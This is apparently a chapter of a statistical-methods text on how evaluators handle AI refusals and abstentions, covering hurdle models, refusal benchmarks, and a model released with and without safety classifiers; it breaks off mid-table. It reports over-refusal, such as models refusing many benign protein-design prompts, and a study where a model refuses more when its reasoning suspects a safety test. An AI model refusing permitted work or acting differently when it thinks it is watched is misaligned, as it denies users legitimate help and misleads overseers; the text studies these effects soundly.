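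In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) found that changing how they handled refusals and unreadable responses made almost no difference. They gave 20 models 224 scenarios, each with two defensible choices and no right answer, to see which cultural values the models favored. They then checked whether the models kept the same order when the topic, the model's assigned role, the language or the sampling temperature changed. The main analysis left out refusals and unreadable responses. An alternative analysis replaced each one with the most common answer from the same model's other runs of that scenario. This changed the measure of agreement, which runs from 0 to 1, by at most 0.0051.

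This check was very unlikely to give a different result. Only 1.79% of the 148,500 English responses were missing, and only 51 of those were explicit refusals. The models also gave the same answer about 99.5% of the time when a scenario was repeated, so filling a gap with the usual answer barely changes a model's average for that scenario. The method can't fill gaps where a model never gave a usable answer to a scenario. Four models had 38 such scenarios in total, which account for 1,140 of the 2,658 missing responses. Of all the missing responses, these consistent failures most resemble policy refusals, and they stayed missing under both rules.

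### Which models and prompts draw refusals

Researchers have fitted the first part of a hurdle model on its own, as a regression for whether the AI model attempts the task. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested how 19 models respond to requests for help with protein design. (An unrelated 2025 benchmark has the same name.) The 141 prompts form 47 sets of three, and each set describes the same kind of task for three different proteins. The "benign" version uses an ordinary human protein, the "borderline" version uses one from a dangerous pathogen, and the "dual-use" version uses one from an organism or toxin under the strictest controls. Each model answered each prompt five times, and a panel of other AI models classified the responses.

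Refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. Across all models, the rate rose from 20% on benign prompts to 34% on borderline prompts and 42% on dual-use ones. The developer's home region explained little of the variation. DeepSeek V3.2, which is Chinese like Kimi K2.6, refused only 0.6% of the time. However, the test for regional differences was weak because it compared only ten American models with six Asian ones, and rates varied widely within both groups.

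The main regression covered 18 of the models and 12,684 responses. It has the form

log[*r* / (1 − *r*)] = constant + provider + task type + risk tier,

where *r* is the probability of refusal and the provider term separates Anthropic's four models from the rest. The odds of refusal, *r* / (1 − *r*), were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models. This doesn't mean that they refused 21 times as often. The published rates for each tier show how different the two comparisons are, and the last column gives the odds ratios that follow from them:

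| Risk tier | Anthropic's models | Other models | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 43.8% | 12.9% | 5 |
| Borderline | 93.1% | 16.5% | 68 |
| Dual-use | 100% | 25.2% | Infinite |

On benign prompts, Anthropic's models refused about 3.4 times as often as the others. The regression assumes the same provider effect in every tier, so its single estimate of 21 averages over very different gaps. The estimate fell to 13 when Weidener and colleagues left out the dual-use prompts. A regression with a separate provider effect in each tier would have no finite estimate for dual-use prompts, since Anthropic's models refused all of them. The problem would be worse for the second part of a hurdle model, because these models' performance on dual-use tasks, with no attempts to measure, could only be extrapolated from the safer tasks.

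The provider effect also describes a whole service, not just a model. The panel gave the same reason, an appeal to safety policy, for 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals. Weidener and colleagues think this points to a small set of standard refusals, which could come from an outside filter, the model's training or both.

The paper uses two definitions of refusal. The rates for individual models count both direct refusals and indirect ones, in which the model deflects or answers a different question. The rates in the table above match a second definition, which leaves out indirect refusals and adds off-topic, cut-off and empty responses. Off-topic and cut-off responses are non-answers but not refusals. The two definitions give similar rates for most models, but GPT-5.4 Mini refused 42% of dual-use requests under the first and 31% under the second.

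### What the two intervals say about independence

Weidener and colleagues give two 95% intervals for the odds ratio of 21. The first, 15 to 30, allows for correlation among responses to the same prompt. The second, 6 to 78, allows for correlation among responses from the same model and is about 3.6 times as wide on the log scale. Discarding about 12 of every 13 independent observations would widen an interval by the same factor.

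The difference is so large because all of a model's responses share the same provider. For that comparison, the 12,684 responses therefore amount to only 18 separate cases, one per model, and four of them are Anthropic's. Adding prompts would give a more precise estimate of how often these four models refuse, but it wouldn't help predict how a fifth would behave. Another version of the regression gave each model and each prompt its own random effect. The variance was 2.70 between models and 0.85 between prompts, so being one standard deviation above average multiplies the odds of refusing by about five for a model and about two and a half for a prompt.

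The narrow interval is reasonable for estimating how these particular models would handle more prompts of the same kind. The wide one is better for a general claim about Anthropic's models, but even that is probably too narrow. Didenko and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that this type of calculation understates uncertainty with fewer than about 50 clusters, and there are 18 here. The calculation also treats the four Anthropic models as independent, although Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are nearly duplicates, with different outcomes in only 6 of 703 matched trials. The study can't support a general claim about how much providers differ, because the provider term compares a single company with all the others.

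Repeated trials of the same prompt are not independent. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that version 4.6 had mostly answered. Each prompt was run five times, for 115 trials in total, and the trial-by-trial comparison showed 112 new refusals, so nearly every repeat of a prompt seems to have had the same outcome. This supports the assumption, at least for these models, that a model either always or never refuses a given task. It also means that five trials of one prompt carry little more information about refusals than one.

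### Different models refuse different tasks

Weidener and colleagues found that different models refused different tasks. The earlier refusal equation has one term for each model and one for each task, so it would fit their data poorly. Anthropic's models refused 84% of requests to design enzymes from ordinary human proteins but 10% of requests to predict a human protein's structure. DeepSeek R1 rarely refused, and nearly all the requests it did refuse were for bioinformatics scripts. Across prompts, its refusal rates were negatively correlated with those of all four Anthropic models. GPT-5.5 refused 97% of scripting requests, while most of Anthropic's models refused scripting less often than other tasks.

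Separate terms for each combination of provider and task type would fit better, but one of the benchmark's eight task types has only three sets of prompts.

The researchers ranked eight task types in advance by how directly someone could use the output, and Anthropic's models tended to refuse benign prompts more often for the higher-ranked types. They report a rank correlation of 0.976, but the published rates give 0.88, which is still strong for eight task types. An evaluator could use such a ranking as a predictor in the refusal equation, but it would be a poor exclusion restriction because tasks with more usable output may also be harder.

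Refusal rates can also change abruptly between versions. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 refused 33% of benign prompts, while Opus 4.7 refused 77%. An evaluator who fitted the refusal equation to Opus 4.6 and applied it to Opus 4.7 would have underestimated the refusal rate by more than 40 percentage points.

### High accuracy on half the cases

Dropping refusals can distort other results besides pass rates and rankings. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) studied the use of AI models to guess people's race from their names and then compare groups. They gave several classifiers the names of 19,998 North Carolina voters whose self-reported race is in the state's voter file, so they could compare each classifier's estimate of a group difference with the true one.

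The table compares three language models, a conventional classifier called pyethnicity, and a combination that uses pyethnicity wherever Claude Haiku gave no label. The two accuracy columns cover the 17,998 voters who reported one of the four categories the classifiers can return. For the last two columns, the true White–Black gaps are 4.3 years in average age and 53 percentage points in Democratic registration.

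| Classifier | Voters labeled | Accuracy on labeled voters | Accuracy on all voters | Error in age gap (years) | Understatement of registration gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.5% | 89.3% | 45.1% | +6.0 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.7% | 78.6% | 71.2% | +1.4 | 27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.6% | 73.5% | 70.3% | +0.5 | 34 |
| pyethnicity | 100% | 78.5% | 78.5% | −0.5 | 26 |
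| Haiku, then pyethnicity | 100% | 78.1% | 78.1% | −0.1 | 26 |

Haiku had the highest accuracy on the voters it labeled, but mainly because it labeled the easy ones. Pyethnicity was slightly more accurate than Haiku on the voters they both labeled, at 90.0% to 89.3%. When Pipal and colleagues kept only pyethnicity's most confident labels, so that it skipped as many voters as Haiku did, its accuracy rose to 94.1%.

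Haiku also had the largest error in the age gap of any method in the study, estimating it at more than 10 years. Because the true race of every voter was known, Pipal and colleagues could split this error exactly. They calculated the age gap from true race among only the voters that Haiku had labeled. The difference between that figure and the gap for all voters is the selection error, and the rest comes from wrong labels:

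6.0 years = 4.4 (selection) + 1.6 (wrong labels).

Almost all of the selection error came from Haiku abstaining by answering "Unknown", not from explicit refusals. The Black voters it called "Unknown" averaged 55 years old, compared with 50 for all Black voters, so the ones it did label skewed young. The Black voters it explicitly refused to label, by contrast, were younger. An analyst who merged abstentions and refusals into one category of missing labels would combine processes that push the result in opposite directions.

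Filling the gaps with pyethnicity's labels nearly eliminated the error in the age gap but increased the error in the registration gap. For registration, Haiku without those labels had the smallest error of any method that uses each voter's most likely label. The harm from missing answers therefore depends on what the researcher is estimating, and can't be judged from the refusal rate or accuracy alone.

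Pipal and colleagues also used the non-answers as data. They started with probabilities based on each voter's surname and address, then updated them using the language model's reply, including the type of non-answer. This raised accuracy for individual voters by 3.9 to 5.4 percentage points but did not clearly improve estimates of the gaps between groups.

### When a refusal looks like a good score

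A refusal scored as zero gets the worst possible result on a capability test, but a polite refusal gets the best possible result on a test for biased language because it contains nothing offensive. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, studied how this affects comparisons between groups. They asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions, in situations such as renting out a room. They asked how the model would feel in one set of prompts and what someone should do in the other, with 360 responses to each set.

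Llama 3.1 produced all 154 confirmed refusals. On the first set, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. On the second set, it refused 58 about North Koreans and 33 about Americans. Bias studies commonly delete refusals before scoring, which would remove this difference from the results.

Including the refusals did not reveal it either. In the first set, a word list for detecting biased language rated the answers about North Koreans 2.16 times as biased as those about Americans. With refusals included, the ratio fell to 1.95. With Mistral as the judge, it fell from 4.96 to 3.78. Each refusal counted as unbiased or nearly so, and the model refused more often when asked about North Koreans, so counting refusals this way made the bias against them look smaller.

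A second word list did appear to detect the difference, but only because the software split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" was on the list of hurtful words. Removing "can" from the list made the effect disappear. The refusal flag was also sensitive to how "can't" was typed. About 20 refusals used a curved apostrophe, and a search for the straight one missed them, which would have cut the ratio of refusal rates in the second set from 1.76 to 1.15.

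Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias in completed answers, the two quantities that a hurdle model on the refusal flag estimates. With refusals removed, Llama supplies 40 of the 160 answers about Americans in the first set but only 17 of the 137 about North Koreans, so the two groups' averages reflect different mixes of models. A regression with a term for each model could correct for this. Only one of the study's models refused anything, so the study shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is. North Korea is also under international sanctions, which may have caused some of the refusals.

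### Two-part models of language-model output

In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) fitted a statistical model with almost exactly this structure. They gave six language models 105 political statements and let them respond freely. Another AI model sorted each response into one of four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer". Two of the six were ordinary versions of ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama 3.2 1B, and the researchers had trained the other four to lean left or right.

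The first stage estimates the chance that a model avoids statement *i*. In its standard form, the equation is

P(avoids statement *i*) = 1 / (1 + exp[−α*ᵢ*(θ − β*ᵢ*)]).

Here θ is the model's tendency to avoid political statements, β*ᵢ* sets how readily statement *i* triggers avoidance, and α*ᵢ* measures how sharply the statement separates models that avoid from models that answer. (The paper prints a minus sign where the denominator needs a plus, which would allow probabilities outside the range 0 to 1.) The second stage uses only the answered statements to estimate a separate θ for how far left or right the answers lean. The distance between "agree" and "strongly agree" can vary by statement.

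ChatGPT avoided 93% of the statements and the ordinary Llama 55%, while the four politically trained models avoided between 0.4% and 13%. Wachter and colleagues conclude that ordinary models mostly avoid politics and that earlier studies overstated their bias by forcing them to choose an answer. The first stage supports the claim about avoidance. The evidence of balance is weaker, because ChatGPT's political score is based on only about 820 of its 11,025 responses. The paper calls the ordinary models balanced because they scored between versions trained to be partisan, but a model with a moderate lean could easily score there too.

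The sample also has the problem shown by the two intervals in RefusalBench. Wachter and colleagues collected 105 responses per model to each statement and counted them as 630 respondents, to meet a guideline for this type of analysis. But the responses came from six models, four of which are modified copies of the other two. Six models are also too few to tell whether a model's tendency to avoid answering is related to its political lean, and the two-stage model doesn't estimate that relationship. Like any hurdle model, it assumes that the answers an AI model gave are a fair guide to those it avoided giving, after accounting for the statement and the AI model.

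*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, described earlier, also fits a hurdle model to language-model output, but all the zeros in its data mean the same thing, so it doesn't need to separate refusals from failures.

No one appears to have published a hurdle model of capability scores that separates refusals from genuine zeros. Fitting one requires graded scores and refusal flags for the same attempts, and most studies have only one of the two. RefusalBench recorded refusals but did not grade the quality of the protein designs. Pass/fail benchmarks have no graded scores and often lack reliable refusal flags too.

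Each of MakeMePay's 250 episodes per model ends with a refusal, a failed attempt that earns nothing, or a donation of up to $100. Apart from the cap on donations, these outcomes match the three branches of the likelihood with a refusal flag. A hurdle model could show whether an AI model's average was low because it refused to play the con artist or because it played the role badly. For Fable 5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, however, the estimated refusal rate would be near 100%, leaving almost no attempts from which to estimate how much they could raise.

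## Experiments that change whether a model answers

A hurdle model on the refusal flag assumes that the chance of declining is a property of the AI model and the task, so that a rate measured in one test applies to the next. It also assumes that, after accounting for the predictors, declining is unrelated to how well the AI model would have done. An evaluator can test both assumptions by giving an AI model the same questions under conditions that change how often it answers. Most experiments of this kind study abstentions, although several papers call them refusals.

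### The Refusal Index

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures how closely a model's abstentions match its errors. Its Refusal Index is the rank correlation, across questions, between the probability that the model declines a question and the probability that it would get it wrong. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to decline the harder of two questions, and 0 if its abstentions have no consistent relation to difficulty.

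An ordinary test can't measure this correlation because it records no answers to the questions the model declined. The method therefore uses two passes. In the first, the instructions let the model return "UNANSWERED". In the second, the model gets only the questions it declined and is told to answer every one. Any question it still declines counts as wrong.

Suppose the 40 tasks that model A declined in the earlier example were abstentions, and that A solves 16 of them on the second pass. The two passes then fill this table:

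| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered on the first pass | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Declined on the first pass | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

If abstentions were unrelated to errors, about 17 tasks (40% of 42) would be both declined and wrong. The actual number is 24. To turn this excess into a correlation, the method uses a Gaussian copula, which describes how two quantities move together as if they came from a joint bell curve, whatever their separate distributions look like. Each task gets two hidden scores with standard normal distributions and a correlation of ρ. One score, *D*, is how strongly the task prompts an abstention, and the other, *W*, is how hard it is. If *r* is the share of tasks declined and *w* the share wrong over both passes, the model declines a task when

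*D* > Φ⁻¹(1 − *r*),

and its answer is wrong when

*W* > Φ⁻¹(1 − *w*).

These cutoffs reproduce the totals of 40 and 42 whatever ρ is. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the ρ that also gives a 24% chance of exceeding both cutoffs, which is 0.46 for model A. A standard formula converts it to a rank correlation:

Refusal Index = (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2) = 0.44.

This is Heckman's selection model for pass/fail scores, with no predictors and with the missing outcomes filled in. The correlation means the same thing as in Heckman's model. Without the second pass, the data show only 42 right, 18 wrong and 40 declined. Those numbers fit a correlation of 0 if A would have solved 70% of the declined tasks, 0.46 if it would have solved 40%, and 0.71 if it would have solved 20%. The second pass supplies the solve rate on the declined tasks, so estimating the correlation needs no exclusion restriction.

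Pan and colleagues also compared the Gaussian copula with three alternatives and reported that it fits best on average. This is weak support for the Gaussian copula, because a two-by-two table with fixed totals has only one number free to vary, and any copula family that can reproduce that number fits perfectly. One of the alternatives, the Student-t copula, includes the Gaussian as a limiting case, so its best fit can't be worse than the Gaussian's. The reported differences probably come from the numerical fitting.

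In a better check with many more runs, the researchers asked each question 100 times and used the share of runs in which the model answered as its probability of answering. They calculated how well that probability separated right answers from wrong ones. Across models, this measure had a correlation of about 0.85 with the index.

### How abstentions relate to errors

The study covered 16 models and five datasets. The main one was SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions described earlier. These are some of the results on it:

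| Model | Declined | Correct when it answered | Refusal Index (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 58% | 0.52 (0.45 to 0.60) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 93% | 37% | 0.52 (0.41 to 0.63) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 74% | 20% | 0.49 (0.45 to 0.53) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 32% | 0.42 (0.36 to 0.49) |
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 36% | 0.28 (0.19 to 0.37) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41% | 14% | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.20) |

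The interval lies above zero for 15 of the 16 models. The exception is Gemma-3-12B, whose published estimate of 0.25 falls outside its interval of −0.07 to 0.19, so at least one of those figures is wrong.

For factual questions, abstention is clearly related to ability, so a hurdle model that assumes otherwise will overestimate accuracy on the declined questions, and the error can be large. Judging from its figures, Claude Sonnet 4 would have answered roughly 20% of the declined questions correctly, which puts its no-refusal score at about 26%, less than half its answered-only score.

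The assumption of a stable rate also fails. Pan and colleagues gave five of the models four versions of the first-pass instructions, ranging from mildly to very cautious. For Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model, the gap between the highest and lowest rates of declining was 93% of its average rate. Across the five models, the standard deviation of the rate averaged 39% of its mean, compared with 9% for the index. Changing the instructions affected how many questions a model declined much more than how well its abstentions tracked its errors.

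The index is still less stable than one of the paper's summary statistics suggests. From the run with the fewest abstentions to the run with the most, the index changed by about 18% of its mean on average, ignoring direction. The paper's figure is only 7% because it averages signed changes, so rises and falls partly cancel. Gemma's index rose by 42%, for example, while another model's fell by 19%.

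The index also depends on the dataset. For the five models tested on every dataset, it averaged 0.48 on questions drawn from Wikipedia, 0.56 on questions accompanied by a misleading passage, 0.32 when the supporting evidence had been removed, and 0.24 when the passages contradicted each other. An analyst could perhaps reuse a correlation estimated under one set of instructions for another set, on the same model and questions, but reusing it on a different benchmark would be much riskier.

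### Adding an "Unknown" option

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, changed how often models answered by adding one answer option. They gave three commercial models 500 true/false logic questions from each of two datasets, FLD and FOLIO. Every question had a definite answer. They then repeated the test with "Unknown" as a third choice.

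| Model and dataset | Accuracy without the option | Accuracy with it | Chose "Unknown" | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% | 76% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% | 93% |
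| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% | 94% |

Adding an "Unknown" option lowered accuracy by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose it on 34.5% of the questions. Ling and colleagues call this "abstention inflation". Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, such as "Triangular", changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model's reasoning described the word "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. On four-choice questions, mostly about science, medicine and general knowledge, the extra option lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

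When the researchers removed the option to abstain and reran the questions on which the models had used it, about 66% of the answers were correct. Some of these were lucky guesses, because guessing alone would get half the questions right. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. Setting this to 66% gives *k* = 32%, so the models knew the answers to about a third of these questions.

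The largest drop in the table, 38.7 points, is mostly the loss of correct guesses. GPT-5.4-nano abstained on 69.4% of the FLD questions, and on the rerun it got 52.5% of those right, which is not distinguishable from chance. Guessing on them would have added about 35 points to its accuracy.

The "Unknown" answers were also probably not all abstentions. Both datasets include other questions whose premises don't settle the conclusion, so that "Unknown" is correct, and the models chose it for 85% of those. A model that picks "Unknown" after failing to find a proof may simply have reached the wrong answer. This fits the models' own explanations, which attributed at least 94.6% of these answers to the question being unanswerable. Such an answer would be a genuine zero, but a hurdle model that flags abstentions by the word "Unknown" would put it in the wrong branch.

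Models abstained fairly consistently on a given prompt. Of the questions on which a model had abstained, 66% drew an abstention on all three further runs, compared with about 8% expected if each run were an independent draw at the model's average rate. The outcome varied on the other third, so a statistical model of repeated attempts that assumes each question is always declined or always answered would be only roughly right. Abstentions were also more common on questions that needed longer proofs, so the number of proof steps would be a useful predictor in the equation for declining.

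### Questions with the images removed

In *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on Japan's licensing exams for doctors, nurses and other health professions. To measure how much the models used pictures, the researchers ran 2,579 illustrated questions with and without the images. Without the images, most models guessed, but GPT-5 declined 11.2% of the questions and GPT-5 mini declined 20.3%, usually explaining that the image had not been provided.

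The main analysis scores these non-answers as wrong. As a control, the researchers asked the models the declined questions again and told them to give their best guess. GPT-5 got 25.0% right and GPT-5 mini 24.5%, where chance is about 20%. On the questions they had answered without images, their accuracies were about 64% and 62%, calculated from the published figures. As with SimpleQA, the models mostly couldn't answer the questions they had declined.

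The size of the image effect, which is the accuracy with images minus the accuracy without them, depends on how the declined questions count:

| Treatment of declined questions | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Scored as wrong | 22.9 points | 23.1 points |
| Left out | 17.0 points | 12.2 points |
| Given the forced-guess accuracy | 20.1 points | 18.1 points |

Xun and colleagues prefer both alternatives to scoring the questions as wrong. Leaving them out seems hard to justify, because it hides the questions where the images helped most. The three sets of figures together imply that, with the images, GPT-5 answered about 70% of those questions correctly and GPT-5 mini about 66%. Scoring them as wrong has a smaller problem, because these two models then miss the lucky guesses that the others get. The forced-guess version avoids both problems and changes the ranking. GPT-5 mini has the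 largest image effect of any model when its non-answers count as wrong, but with forced guesses it falls behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 20.4 points.

The control also helps show why the models declined to answer. If GPT-5 had been refusing medical questions on policy grounds, its forced answers should have been about as accurate as the ones it gave voluntarily. Their accuracy was near chance, which suggests that it abstained because it didn't know the answers.

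### When rewording changes which items get answers

Evaluators often use AI models as judges to grade other models' output, and these judges can also decline to answer. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether each of 25 judges gave the same verdict on an item under two equivalent wordings of the instructions. Every judge graded all 880 items, which cover four kinds of judgment, such as whether a statement is accurate or which of two passages better answers a query.

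On the passage task, Claude Sonnet refused 24.7% of requests and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1%, while the other judges refused none. The providers flagged these responses as declined, so they are probably policy refusals. The passages come from COVID-19 research, which a biology filter could plausibly catch.

JudgeSense calculates agreement only from the items that a judge answered under both wordings. For Sonnet, this drops about a quarter of the items if it refused the same ones each time, and about half if it never refused the same item twice. Rewording can change whether a judge answers, so it partly determines which items remain, and agreement on those items may differ from agreement overall. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how often a judge refused exactly one of the two wordings, along with worst-case bounds on agreement. They also compare judges on the items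 that every judge answered.

Sonnet's results show why refusals and unreadable output need separate labels. Another 22.4% of its responses on the passage task were complete but unreadable, and JudgeSense counts those as disagreements. Its agreement between wordings was only 58%, but its agreement with itself on identical prompts was only 79%. Under the benchmark's own rule, 79% is too low to interpret the effect of rewording.

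The "Unknown" experiment shows how comparing only answered items can bias results. Without the "Unknown" option, the three models averaged about 79% accuracy. With it, they averaged about 91% on the questions they still answered. The models had mostly stopped answering the questions they were likely to get wrong, so an analyst who saw only those two figures might wrongly conclude that offering "Unknown" makes a model better at logic. The same error can occur when comparing answered-only scores between two prompts, languages or versions of a model, if the change affects which tasks get an answer.

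### Refusals and signs of being tested

Policy refusals can also vary between runs of the same prompt. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran the open-weight model Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests. They chose the requests that most often led the model to mention in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Another AI model then sorted the runs by what Qwen3-32B wrote about testing in its reasoning.

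| What the reasoning said | Share of runs | Refusal rate, all runs | Refusal rate, averaged by prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of a test | 65.1% | 34.7% | 38.8% |
| A test of abilities | 10.4% | 42.6% | 48.7% |
| A test of safety limits | 10.9% | 79.8% | 73.6% |
| A test of both | 7.2% | 54.1% | 59.0% |
| A test of something unspecified | 4.0% | 77.2% | 69.8% |

Zhuang and Aranguri warn that these figures show only a correlation and that mentions of testing are spread unevenly across the prompts. Some requests may both look more like tests and draw more refusals. The last column reduces this problem by giving each prompt equal weight, which shrinks the gap between "no mention" and "safety limits" from 45 points to 35. Differences between prompts can't explain the whole link, because refusal rates also differed between runs of the same prompt, depending on how the model described the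 test. But the cause could run the other way if reasoning that is already heading toward a refusal is more likely to bring up safety limits. The paper also presents an experiment that altered the reasoning directly as causal evidence, but the paper contradicts itself about the direction of the effect, so the experiment does not settle the question.

A refusal rate measured in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. If recognizing a test makes a model refuse more, the as-deployed score from an obvious test will be too low. This study can't show how large that error would be, because it used one main model and requests selected for how often they prompted mentions of testing. It also didn't grade the quality of the answers, so it can't show whether refusals are related to ability.

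### Forced answers and willing ones

The two-pass method assumes that a forced answer is as good as the one the model would have given willingly. Pan and colleagues checked this by comparing questions that a model answered under two different prompts, one of which forces an answer. The two answers were either both right or both wrong more than 90% of the time. This is weak evidence because the models were wrong on most SimpleQA questions. A model that gets 5% right would reach 90% agreement even if its correct answers under the two prompts were independent. The check also leaves out the questions that matter most, those the model answers only when forced, because it can only compare questions answered under both prompts.

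The logic experiment suggests that the chance to abstain changes a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. Ling and colleagues used a separate program to read the conclusion from each model's written reasoning. Overall, the program failed to find the correct conclusion in 37.0% of cases when the "Unknown" option was available, compared with 34.4% when it was not. On the questions where the models abstained, the failure rate rose from 49.7% to 59.4%, although the program is not very accurate on those questions. If the reasoning does change, a forced answer would be somewhat better than what the model had worked out when it abstained.

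A larger problem is that these correlations may not apply to policy refusals, and Pan and colleagues caution that their index may not extend to safety refusals. Policy refusals aren't aimed at likely errors, so their correlation could be zero, or negative if the policy blocks subjects on which the model does well. If an analyst used the correlation of 0.46 from the worked example, model A's estimated no-refusal score would be 0.58. But if A's 40 refusals came from a filter unrelated to task difficulty, the true score would be 0.70, and the estimate would understate a dangerous capability. Analysts have to estimate the correlation for policy refusals from the refused tasks themselves, for instance by rerunning them with an outside filter removed.

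## One model tested with and without refusing safeguards

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one AI model under two names, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. They have the same weights, but Fable has extra safety classifiers that stop it from answering many requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Evaluators seldom learn how a model would have done on the tasks it refused. Mythos's scores come close to showing this for Fable, so evaluators can use them to check estimates of what Fable would score without refusals.

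### How Fable and Mythos differ

The classifiers are separate AI systems that screen requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the release, lists their targets as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor (distillation), and work on building frontier language models. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes automatically to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and the app notifies the user. In the programming interface that most evaluators use, a flagged request by default returns a refusal with a reason code, but developers can turn on the fallback. The same benchmark can therefore give different scores depending on how the evaluator connects to the model.

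Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. It had tuned them cautiously to release the model sooner, and it had most biology and chemistry requests fall back to Opus 4.8. Mythos went only to vetted partners, mainly organizations that defend critical software.

Mythos can still refuse. Anthropic lifted its safeguards only in some areas, and Mythos has the same weights as Fable, so it keeps any refusals learned in training. A helpful-only version would measure dangerous capabilities better, but on ordinary benchmarks Mythos's score should be close to Fable's no-refusal score.

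Benchmarks that rarely trigger the classifiers support this. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, Mythos scored 95.5% and Fable 95%. On the harder SWE-bench Pro they scored 80.3% and 80%, and on OSWorld-Verified, which tests computer use, both scored 85.0%. ProgramBench, by contrast, requires a model to rebuild a program from its compiled form. Anthropic gives no separate Fable score because the cyber classifiers block this central task. Mythos passed 84% to 93% of the hidden tests, depending on how many working sessions it had.

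### Three leaderboards, three rules

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable before its release with the fallback turned on and published one blended score for each benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, Fable scored 53%, more than 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8. Opus answered 9% of the questions instead of Fable.

We can't tell from the blended score and the fallback rate how many questions Fable solved itself. If Opus got all of the 9% of questions it answered right, Fable's as-deployed score would be 44%, slightly below Opus's own score of about 46%. If Opus got none of them right, Fable's score would be 53%. A reasonable guess is that Opus did about as well on these questions as on the rest, which would put Fable at about 49% and keep it in first place.

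Vals AI, another independent tester, also used Opus 4.8 as a fallback. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the programming interface had refused many requests, especially in biology and cybersecurity. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, reports that Vals AI also published scores that count every refusal as a failure. Having both makes it possible to separate the two models' contributions. Let *b* be the blended score, *f* the score with fallback-assisted tasks counted as failures, and *d* the share of tasks that used the fallback. Then

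success rate on unassisted tasks = *f* / (1 − *d*),

success rate on assisted tasks = (*b* − *f*) / *d*.

An overall average can hide large effects on individual benchmarks. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable's score on one science benchmark by almost 38 points, but lowered its score on the Vals Index, a composite of several benchmarks, only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

The third rule comes from *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,490 long professional tasks, 150 of them public. A program scores each result from 0 to 1. Snorkel AI's page for the updated benchmark, *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, distinguishes the pass rate (the share of tasks completed in full) from the average score, which includes partial credit. For Fable, the evaluators reported one pass rate for tasks it completed alone, another for tasks diverted to Opus 4.8, and a composite.

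These tests have both graded scores and refusal flags, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives only averages. Fitting a hurdle model requires the results for each task.

Fallback rates also come in different units. Artificial Analysis recorded fallback on about 8% of tasks for Fable 5 and 4% of output tokens (the pieces of text a model produces) for its successor, Fable 5.1. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a long task can trigger a classifier at any step, so the share of tasks affected can be much higher than the share of text. The rate also varies with the type of work. Artificial Analysis recorded fallback on only 2% of the tasks in GDPval-AA, its test of office and professional work.

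### How many Agents' Last Exam tasks did Fable refuse?

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* says that Fable refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam. Its pass rate was 22.8% on the tasks it completed alone, 17.6% on those diverted to Opus, and 22.0% overall. These numbers don't fit together. If 35% of tasks had been diverted, the composite would be

0.65 × 22.8% + 0.35 × 17.6% = 21.0%.

A composite of 22.0% implies that only about 15% were diverted.

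The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 suggest which number is wrong. It scored 23.8% on Fable's unassisted tasks and 24.0% in the composite comparison. If each model attempted each task once, the unassisted scores of 22.8% and 23.8% match 23 and 24 passes out of 101 tasks, and no other total below 150 gives both percentages. The composite scores of 22.0% and 24.0% match 33 and 36 passes out of the 150 public tasks. Subtracting the 101 unassisted tasks from 150 leaves 49 diverted tasks, or 33%, close to the reported 35%.

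| | Tasks | Fable (with Opus on diverted tasks) | GPT-5.5 |
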